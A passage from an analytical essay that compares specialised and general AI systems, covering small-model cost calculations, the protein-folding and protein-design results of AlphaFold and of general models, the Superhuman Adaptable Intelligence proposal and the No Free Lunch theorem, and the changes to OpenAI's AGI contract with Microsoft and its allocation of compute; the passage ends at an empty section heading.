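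Speed may be a more lasting reason than skill to use specialised policies. A²-WLA issues 30 commands per second and revises its plan about once a second, while the general models took several minutes for at most 40 actions. Astra missed objects on a moving conveyor belt, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests on real hardware, its unsafe movements damaged equipment. General models are getting faster, and the best rate in Leet and colleagues' tests rose 4.4-fold in the same four months. But a large model on a distant server will always need some time to reply, and that delay matters in tasks such as catching a falling cup.

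### The cost argument for small models

Even where a general model is good enough, it may be needlessly expensive. An agent calls its language model many times during a job, mostly for routine steps such as choosing a tool, filling in the fields it requires or summarising a page. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA, argues that a small model tuned for one of these steps can do it just as well. The paper defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion weights. It estimates that running a model with 7 billion weights costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion.

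They recommend that a company record its agent's calls, group them into recurring kinds, fine-tune a small model for each kind, and keep the general model for the rest. For three open-source agents, they estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls.

The saving is easy to calculate. Let C be the monthly cost of sending every call to the general model, f the share of that spending that moves to small models, r the number of times cheaper the small models are, and M the monthly cost of maintaining them. Then

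saving = fC(1 − 1/r) − M.

Prices vary by provider and change often, so the round numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose an insurer's agent makes a million calls a month, each using 2,000 tokens, and the general model costs $5 per million tokens. The monthly bill is $10,000. If 60% of the calls move to small models that cost one-twentieth as much, the bill falls to $4,300, a saving of $5,700 before maintenance. If an engineer's time to retrain and test the small models costs $5,000 a month, the net saving is only $700. An insurer with ten times as many calls and the same engineering cost would save $52,000. The financial case for small models is therefore much stronger in large, repetitive operations than in small ones.

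Falling prices weaken the financial case for a specialist. If both kinds of model halved in price, the small insurer would save $2,850 on calls by using the specialist and still pay the engineer $5,000. Developers can also make general models cheaper to use without changing them. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that a leaner interface gave robot agents running on GPT-6 Astra a 14% higher success rate with 65% fewer tokens.

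If the small models got one call in a thousand wrong that the general model would have got right, and each mistake cost $10 to fix, the insurer would lose $6,000 a month on its 600,000 routine calls, which is more than it saved. Belcak and colleagues answer that tuning makes small models reliable on narrow jobs. NVIDIA's small Nano model supports this, since it made large gains from special training in contest programming. Belcak and colleagues also consider the objection that large providers can run general models cheaply by keeping their processors busy with many customers' requests, and concede that this depends on the circumstances.

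The argument for small models is partly about size rather than specialisation. Developers also sell small general models, and if one of these can fill in a form correctly without tuning, the insurer gets most of the saving without needing the engineer. Small models need tuning more because of their current quality than because of any lasting limit, whereas a small model will probably always cost less to run than a large one of the same design.

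### Choosing which model to call

A system with several models needs a router to decide which model handles each request, and the router's mistakes can cancel the specialists' advantage. The simplest router is a fixed list, like the one Liang and colleagues used for their bank of policies, but a list works only for tasks that somebody has already tested. The auction in *Economy of Minds* routes requests without a central controller, but it uses computation at every step because every agent has to read the situation to decide whether to bid.

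ASPEC, the system that gives each specialist its own memory, keeps its team by default, which is cheaper than redesigning it and lets the specialists build on their experience. *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* describes a small neural network that compares each new question with the current team of specialists and decides whether to keep the team or have a large model redesign it. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the underlying model, ASPEC correctly answered 62.8% of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 56.3% for the model alone.

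A general model can also supervise a specialist. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a trained robot policy proposed each movement and Astra either kept it or corrected it. Of 42,750 steps, 85.6% followed the trained policy and 14.4% came from Astra's corrections or its own movements. This division of labour suits the two models' strengths, but it saves less money than one might expect from the percentages, because Astra had to check every proposal.

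Liang and colleagues' coordinator, the general model that helps their robot recover, steps in only when monitoring detects something abnormal. On the public test, a coordinator with 27 billion weights added 4.8 percentage points to the bank's success rate. On the organisers' hidden test, a memory limit forced them to use a model with 2 billion weights, and the complete system did only 1.1 points better than a separate entry without a coordinator. The tests differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Liang and colleagues also found that the smaller model was worse at judging when to intervene and sometimes interrupted the robot for no reason. Tuning the smaller model for the job might have improved its judgement. Still, deciding whether something has gone wrong may be the step that benefits most from a general model, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a robot might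 fail to make coffee.

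## AlphaFold and the proposal to aim for specialists

Advocates of specialised AI have their best example in AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Myoglobin, for instance, stores oxygen in muscle because its shape includes a pocket that holds iron. Finding a shape in the laboratory is slow and expensive because researchers usually have to purify the protein, crystallise it and study how X-rays scatter off the crystals.

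AlphaFold's first version won the 2018 round of CASP, a protein-structure prediction contest held every two years. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, AlphaFold 2, the 2021 version, was almost 90% accurate, compared with at most 60% for earlier systems. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with David Baker, a university researcher who designs proteins.

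### Protein-specific parts and general ones

AlphaFold 2 contains a good deal of knowledge about proteins. It first searches databases for similar proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. If two positions in the chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often comes with a mutation at the other, so positions that change together are probably neighbours. The designers also built some geometry into the neural network. It keeps an estimate for every pair of amino acids and revises these estimates three at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C.

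Other parts came from general research. AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, a technique first developed for translating languages that lets a network relate every part of its input to every other part. It also learned by filling in hidden letters in the lined-up sequences, a method its designers took from language models. For AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, they replaced the part that assembles the shape with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators.

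DeepMind had pursued general AI since its founding in 2010, and this did not prevent it from building AlphaFold. The pursuit probably helped by attracting money and machine-learning researchers. But AlphaFold came from a team that worked specifically on protein folding for years, not from a general system that was asked to fold proteins.

AlphaFold also turned out to be commercially valuable. DeepMind at first kept the weights of AlphaFold 3 confidential. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, DeepMind had to balance scientists' access against the drug-discovery plans of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. Academic researchers had already started an open alternative, OpenFold, in 2021, and drug companies that did not want to depend on Google helped pay for it.

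### Predicting whole structures in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their general models could do protein work that had previously needed specialised ones. Ouyang recounts in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that people on social media began to declare specialised models dead. This was premature for AlphaFold's own task, predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence.

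The usual measure of a predicted protein structure is the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the predicted shape gets closer to the real one. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, found that chains folded at random score about 0.14, and that four leading chat models without tools averaged between 0.15 and 0.22. In OpenAI's own tests, average scores rose quickly, from 0.16 for GPT-5.6 to 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for an unreleased research model, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026). ESMFold2, a specialised model that the research organisation Biohub (2026) released in May, scored 0.93.

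Coding agents predict protein structures better when they can search databases of known proteins. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on proteins from the 2024 CASP contest and barred them from using other neural networks. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect how much of the protein chain lies near its true position. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 with database access and 24.1 without. When the databases held a close relative of the target protein, the agents scored close to AlphaFold 3. When a search found no relative, they scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3. Copying a relative's shape is a sensible method that biologists used long before AlphaFold, but it fails on the proteins they know least about.

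Computers can check programs and formal proofs easily and reliably, and much of general agents' success in these areas comes from running their work through a checker and correcting the mistakes. A predicted protein structure is harder to check without a laboratory. In Zheng's test, physics software that estimates how plausible a shape is barely beat chance at picking the better of an agent's two attempts. This may be one reason general models have caught up more slowly in protein folding than in programming.

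Specialists also continue to win CASP, the contest that made AlphaFold famous. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places there in 2026, including the one for single proteins, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several specialised prediction programs side by side and selects the best of their results.

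### Designing new proteins

General models do much better at design, which is the reverse of predicting a protein's structure. A researcher who wants a small protein that attaches to a molecule on a cancer cell, for example, needs both a shape that would fit and a sequence that would fold into that shape. In 2025 OpenAI was still training a separate model, GPT-4b micro, for protein work. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins using only reasoning and code. The table combines the folding scores above with test results from Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) and IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*.

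| Computer test | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a given fragment | 43.7% (research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% (research model) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule sits on a protein | about 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole structure (TM-score) | 0.38 (research model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

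The comparison in the first row somewhat favours the general model, because RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and protein designers were already using its successor, RFdiffusion3. The design tests also relied on specialised software. OpenAI judged each design by the shape that this software predicted it would probably fold into.

The same was true in the laboratory. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five targets. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed the sequences, and others helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. Eighteen of the 35 were for a single target, and only one was for the hardest. The original RFdiffusion study reported higher success rates, although these depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates before testing.

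In another experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself for existing shapes, and 123 of its proteins attached to their targets. Thirty-eight of these matched the original sequence at only 30% to 50% of positions, so the model had not simply copied it. But OpenAI has not disclosed the biological data used in training, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from memorised data and how much from inference. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* quotes Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, as saying that key stages still need specialised systems. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI* cites Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, who expects specialists to keep an edge on most individual tasks.

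Most general agents openly use specialised models. In August 2026 Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed working proteins for 14 of 15 targets. According to Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas* (2026), people chose the targets and wrote a protocol. Claude then researched each target, decided where a protein should attach, and ran specialised models that generated and ranked the candidates. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (26.8%) attached. No human experts attempted the same targets with the same tools and budget, so the experiment does not show whether Claude did better than experts would have.

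Horsman (2026) argues in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude had not learned any new protein physics, and that the advance came from coordinating models designers already used every day. He points to Anthropic's instructions, about 30,000 tokens of advice on which tools to use, which scores to trust and what tends to go wrong. The DENDRAL group spent years turning this kind of expert knowledge into formal rules, whereas a general model can use it when it is written in ordinary prose.

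Written instructions are not always enough for a language model to use a specialised tool. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, Teneggi (2026) connected a language model to Rosetta, a program that designs proteins by simulating their physics. With instructions alone, the model often failed to produce commands that Rosetta could run, so it needed purpose-built software between the two. With that software, it matched specialised models and human experts on ordinary proteins, and did about as well on proteins with unusual building blocks, which specialised neural networks cannot handle.

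General models also improve specialised ones. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that a general model rewrote the code of more than 30 specialised biology models in under four weeks and made them about four times as fast on average. Money spent on general models may therefore benefit biologists who never use a chatbot.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

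Goldfeder and three colleagues want the rest of the field to follow AlphaFold's example. In February 2026 they proposed that researchers give up AGI as a goal and aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). One of them is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and led AI research at Meta for years. They define SAI as AI that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns a new task rather than by how many tasks it can already perform.

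Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to give the best results, and conclude that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". Engineers would combine several specialists where a job needs several skills. They argue that researchers should stop treating specialisation as a failing, but do not claim that generality is bad.

### Whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues begin with human intelligence, which most definitions of AGI take as their standard. Evolution shaped people for survival, so walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, while for computers it is the other way round. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer can beat him. They argue that human-level AI should not be called "general" if people are specialists who cannot see what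 they are bad at.

LeCun had made the same case on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that the generality of human intelligence was an illusion. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

A universal intelligence would act intelligently in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Hassabis made a different claim about the brain, that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He called both brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is the idealised computer with unlimited memory that Alan Turing described in 1936. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He thought it amazing that creatures who evolved to hunt and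 gather had invented chess, science and the 747 airliner. Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they have not confused the two ideas, because people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain were roughly a Turing machine, its limited memory, time and attention would let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right that people can learn only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 possible settings. If each setting can have the answer yes or no, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of answers, a number with 309 digits, and nobody could memorise most of them. But nearly all of them are random lists that nobody would want to learn. People can be hopeless at almost every conceivable task and still be good at most of the tasks they care about. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because a 1990s laptop could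 also compute anything computable with enough time and memory, and it was not intelligent.

Most definitions of AGI only compare AI with people. They do not assume that people can do everything, and the word "general" does not usually mean that. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they set the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think people are general may settle for imitating them. This is a reasonable objection to goals that stop at human abilities, but not a reason to prefer specialised systems.

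### The No Free Lunch theorem

Their mathematical argument relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the version that David Wolpert proved in 1996. Every learning method has an average accuracy of 50% on cases it has not seen, if every possible way of sorting a set of things into yes and no is counted equally.

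An example with three mushrooms, A, B and C, shows why. Each is either edible (yes) or poisonous (no), which makes eight possible worlds. A learner finds out whether A and B are edible and has to guess whether C is. The table compares a learner that assumes C is like B with one that assumes the opposite.

| A | B | C | "C is the same as B" | "C is the opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
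| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four worlds out of eight, and no rule could do better. Once the learner has seen that A is edible and B is poisonous, only two worlds remain, one in which C is edible and one in which it is poisonous. Any guess about C is right in exactly one of them. More generally, if there are n mushrooms and the learner has seen m, 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ worlds still fit the evidence, and any unseen mushroom is edible in exactly half of them.

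This applies to specialists too. An expert's rule for mushrooms averages 50% over all eight worlds, and does better only if the real world fits the expert's assumptions. The theorem therefore supports Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that good performance depends on making the right assumptions about a problem, but it does not show that those assumptions have to be narrow.

Goldblum and colleagues reply that the real world has patterns, so real problems are not an even sample of all possible ones. If each of the two worlds in which all three mushrooms are alike is three times as common as each of the other six, the learner that assumes C is like B is right in 8 cases out of 12, and the learner that assumes the opposite is right in only 4. The assumption that similar things tend to go together is useful for many other problems.

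One way to make the idea of a pattern precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A million repetitions of "yes" have a very short program. A random sequence usually has no program much shorter than itself, and at most about one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter. Real datasets, by contrast, compress well.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even on data they weren't designed for. They rearranged tables of data on airline delays and web page clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks fitted the true labels more readily than random ones. Language models favoured simple number sequences even before training. A single method can therefore do well on many real problems. Transformers, the networks inside large language models,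 are an example, having replaced a variety of special-purpose methods for text and images.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem mainly against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. Few researchers define it so broadly. Legg and Marcus Hutter came closest with their measure of universal intelligence, but it gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones, so a result that weights every problem equally has little bearing on it.

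The theorem also concerns learning methods, not the systems they produce. Biohub used a language model's method on 2.8 billion protein sequences, and OpenAI used a similar method on a much broader mixture of data. So neither the theorem nor the reply to it can settle whether it is better to train one system on everything or a separate system for each subject.

### Limited resources and negative transfer

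Goldfeder and colleagues make a more practical argument about resources. If a developer spreads a fixed amount of energy over more and more tasks, each task gets less, and over infinitely many tasks each gets nothing. But this assumes that effort on one task doesn't help with the others.

Suppose 100 teams each have $1 million for a different task, and nine-tenths of the work, such as learning to read instructions, is common to all the tasks. Working separately, each team spends $900,000 on the common part and $100,000 on its own task. If they pool their money, they can spend $90 million on the common part and still have $100,000 for each task. This is roughly the argument for general-purpose models. But someone who cares about only one task could put the whole $100 million into it, which would leave $10 million for that task's particular needs instead of $100,000. If only a tenth of the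 work were common, the specialist would have $90 million for those needs and the generalist $900,000 per task. Specialisation is therefore most worthwhile when one task matters a great deal and has little in common with others, as is arguably true of protein folding.

Negative transfer would make pooling worse than this calculation suggests. It occurs when training on one task worsens performance on another, because the model has too little room for both or the tasks push its weights in opposite directions. In the simplest case, a model has a single weight, w, and one task needs w = 1 while another needs w = −1. Training on both minimises (w − 1)² + (w + 1)², which gives w = 0 and an error of 1 on each task. Two specialists would have no error, and neither would a single model with two weights if it could identify the task and use a different weight for each.

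Liu and colleagues' experiment, Calpha, gives an idea of how much performance a real model can lose by combining general and specialised skills. To make one language model that could both discuss proteins and predict their structures, they connected Qwen3.5-9B, a general model with 9 billion weights, to a model that reads protein sequences and to SimpleFold, which generates structures. When a user asks for a structure, Qwen passes its internal representation of the protein to SimpleFold. On their main test of 334 proteins, the combined system scored 0.808, compared with 0.822 when SimpleFold received the protein data directly. The gap was larger for long proteins. Qwen's accuracy on 350 general-knowledge and reasoning questions also fell, from 77.4% to 70.3%.

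The language model did not improve the folding, and it got worse at other things. It is hard to tell how much of the loss is lasting. Three-quarters of the language training was on protein tasks, so the model may have forgotten what it practised less, and a larger model or a different mixture might have lost less. Sun and colleagues' computer-use agent had trouble learning five programs at once until they trained it in a better order. OpenAI's models have improved at protein work from one generation to the next, as well as at programming and mathematics.

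Many leading models also contain specialisation that users never see. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each piece of text to a few groups of weights, called experts, and leaves the rest idle. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, for example, uses a tenth of its weights at a time. Goldfeder and colleagues regard the use of such models as an admission that specialisation works better than sharing all the weights uniformly.

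Developers use this design mainly because it lets a model store more without doing more computation per word. The division of work among the experts develops during training and need not match subjects such as law or chemistry. The argument also weakens the larger claim, because Goldfeder and colleagues allow that one system might fold both proteins and laundry as well as the specialists if it developed specialists inside itself. It is then hard to see what could count against their view, since any general system that matched ESMFold2 might have done so through hidden specialisation. Its users would still have one system instead of two, which is what those who pursue AGI want.

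### The bitter lesson

The results in contest programming fitted the bitter lesson, which Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew from the history of several fields in a 2019 essay. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs that tried to reason like chess masters. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods based on rules about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton found the lesson bitter because the losing approach is usually more satisfying to work on.

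Goldfeder and colleagues accept this point, though it may look like an argument against specialists. They distinguish knowledge of a subject from concentration on it. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system as computation grows, but they think such a system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

The successors of AlphaFold 2 fit this well. ESMFold replaced the aligned sequences of related proteins with a language model trained on protein sequences, and SimpleFold uses a standard transformer. In Liu and colleagues' main test, ESMFold scored 0.869 and SimpleFold 0.842. Both contain much less built-in knowledge than AlphaFold 2 but are still specialists. Knowledge of proteins is still useful, though. The best score, 0.938, went to OpenDDE, which does use aligned sequences.

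Specialisation also lost its value in contest programming. OpenAI gave o1-ioi extra training on programming problems, but o3 did better without the specialised procedure. Goldfeder and colleagues' distinction therefore describes some fields better than others, and general models could still overtake specialised ones in protein folding. The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.16 to 0.38 within a few generations, but they would have to more than double again to match ESMFold2. On proteins without known relatives, the agents may also have to learn something they cannot look up.

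### Whether the goal is different from AGI

A system that could learn any human task and outperform people at it would meet most definitions of AGI and exceed several. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is close to that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. They differ from him mainly in refusing to call this ability general and in rejecting human performance as the benchmark.

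Their proposal is also in tension with their arguments, because SAI can learn nearly anything while the arguments favour systems that do one thing. The proposal and the arguments are compatible if a general learner produces the specialists, perhaps one for proteins and another for laundry. Developers already do something similar when they fine-tune a general model or give it a scaffold. But that learner would be general in the sense that many people who pursue AGI have in mind, and Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to AGI.

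SAI is not clearly easier to measure than AGI either. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition of AGI, "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks. But measuring the speed of learning also requires a list of tasks, and they leave open which tasks count as useful. Speed also depends on earlier experience. A system that has trained on a million chess games will learn a chess variant faster than one that has never seen a board, but it is not necessarily more adaptable. Chollet's definition corrects for prior knowledge and experience, while the published SAI metric measures only speed.

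The substantive difference is mostly about which kind of model to build. Goldfeder and colleagues say that SAI does not require any particular design, but they criticise large language models at length and recommend world models. A world model is a learned internal simulation that predicts how a situation will develop, including the effects of the system's own actions. A robot with a good world model could predict that a cup will fall if it lets go, and plan accordingly without predicting every pixel of the scene. LeCun made the same connection in a talk in Paris in February 2025. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as preferring the name Advanced Machine Intelligence and calling for systems that learn world models from their senses, remember and plan.

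One of their objections to language models is that errors accumulate. If a model makes a mistake on each word with probability e, its chance of writing n words without one is (1 − e)ⁿ. With one mistake per thousand words, that is 37% for 1,000 words and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 words. But the objection assumes that the model cannot correct its mistakes. Models such as o3 find and fix their own errors in programming contests, and agents that write Lean proofs do so dozens of times in one task. The objection is stronger where the model gets no feedback on its errors, as in protein folding, or where a mistake cannot be undone, as when a robot drops a glass.

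Hassabis shares some of these doubts. Fortune (2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he and LeCun both said that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Bouchard (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, notes that Hassabis had listed world models among the missing pieces, along with continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. Hassabis and LeCun still disagree about how much is missing. LeCun has called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", while Hassabis, according to The Decoder, thinks AGI is possible within five years. Also in The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who helps to lead the work on Gemini, makes much the same point as Goldfeder and colleagues, that today's models still lack the ability to learn from experience. Two of the world models that Goldfeder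 and colleagues recommend as starting points, Genie 2 and Dreamer 4, come from Google DeepMind, so a company that pursues AGI is already funding some of the research they want.

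## OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence: products, research and money

Any company pursuing AGI has to decide how much money, staff and computing power to devote to products along the way. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and coding agents while it works towards AGI. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, decided to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. If products take resources away from general research, that research should have suffered at OpenAI but not at SSI.

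### OpenAI's definition and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company promised to try to build such systems safely and for everyone's benefit, and said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. This mission does not require OpenAI to sell anything, but large models are expensive to train, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019.

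OpenAI and Microsoft had to settle what would happen to Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology at that point. A great deal of money therefore depended on when OpenAI reached AGI, which the Charter's definition cannot determine. Willison remarks that a contract that depends on AGI needs a more concrete definition.

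In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI by profit. The Information, which saw documents that OpenAI had given its investors, reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that OpenAI had capped what its shareholders could earn. The figure therefore makes sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft could not lose the technology until OpenAI's systems could earn the full return. It is less useful for describing AGI, since a thousand specialised products might earn $100 billion and a brilliant research system without customers would earn nothing. The definition also meant that OpenAI could free itself from Microsoft only by building things that people would pay for.

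That day was probably a long way off. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit before 2029. If it made ten billion dollars a year from then on, it would reach the required total in 2038. However, the reported wording required only that the systems be *able* to earn the money, which left room for argument. Fortune reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Both reports can be right if OpenAI was the judge of what its systems could earn.

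The companies rewrote the agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company. Microsoft took a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion at the time, and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* reports that an independent panel of experts would now have to confirm any declaration of AGI. According to OpenAI's announcement, the company would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. If that share were a fifth and OpenAI's revenue were $30 billion a year, the panel's confirmation would save OpenAI $6 billion a year. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which it could hardly pay for without selling products.

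In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their payment terms. OpenAI will pay Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), this phrase ended the condition that payments would last until AGI.

| | Reported terms from 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
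| Test for AGI | Systems able to earn investors about $100 billion | A panel confirms OpenAI's declaration | None needed for payments |
| Microsoft's access to the technology | Ends at AGI | Through 2032, AGI included | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | Until the panel confirms AGI | Through 2030, with a cap |

Five months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day look back on the model as the moment AGI arrived, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Under the October terms, a formal declaration that AGI had arrived would have triggered a review by the panel and put OpenAI's payments in question. By September 2026 Brockman could make his remark without affecting what either company owed.

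### How OpenAI divided its computing power

A chip answering a customer's question cannot run an experiment at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that all the leading AI companies are short of processing power for both research and products, so they have to choose.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) relied on ten current and former employees, who linked the change to the departure of several senior staff. OpenAI faced strong competition from Google and Anthropic at the time. Three of those who left had rather different complaints.

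Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led the development of o1, left in January after nearly seven years. He wanted to work on continual learning. He wrote to colleagues that he was leaving to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI repeatedly turned down his requests for more resources, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Andrea Vallone, who joined Anthropic, had led product research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress. The economist Tom Cunningham had left in September 2025, complaining of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and informal promotion of the company.

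Only Tworek's case is good evidence that products took resources from long-term research. Even his leaves some doubt, because a chief scientist may refuse a request simply to pursue an idea he thinks is more promising. The work OpenAI favoured was not specialised, since ChatGPT runs on general-purpose models. Continual learning is one of the abilities Hassabis thinks are still missing for AGI, so the choice was between improving a general product now and trying to build a more general system later.

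In March 2026 OpenAI cut products too. It closed Sora, a video-generation app that had gone viral a few months before, dropped plans for video in ChatGPT, and stopped trying to handle shoppers' purchases itself. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff the company was pausing all "side quests" to concentrate on coding and other productive uses, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Sora had used a lot of computing power without making a profit. Business Today's *OpenAI kills Sora as Sam Altman bets the company on coders* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also merging ChatGPT's desktop app, its coding tool Codex and its browser into one program, and working more on agents, which business customers are most willing to pay for.

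Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, reports that the Sora team would turn to simulating the physical world, as groundwork for robots. Goldfeder and colleagues want more research of this kind, which will probably earn nothing for years. So in March a consumer product gave way partly to another product and partly to long-term research, whereas in the Financial Times' account long-term research had given way to a product. Neither decision shows how OpenAI divides its resources overall. In late 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mentioned public estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, apart from the cost of serving customers. That is a large research budget, even though OpenAI's staff complain that products come first.

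Coding agents also contribute more to general AI than a video app does, because some of what a model learns from programming carries over to other work, as the histories of o3 and Claude Code suggest. A company that wants both revenue and AGI therefore has good reason to choose coding, where the two goals compete less for resources than they would with a shopping assistant.

More senior people left in August 2026, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Brockman presented the business-side changes as a new focus, saying that the way OpenAI deploys its technology is changing rapidly. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists departures from the safety side, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. People leave companies for many reasons, so these departures are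 weak evidence about budgets.

### Safe Superintelligence

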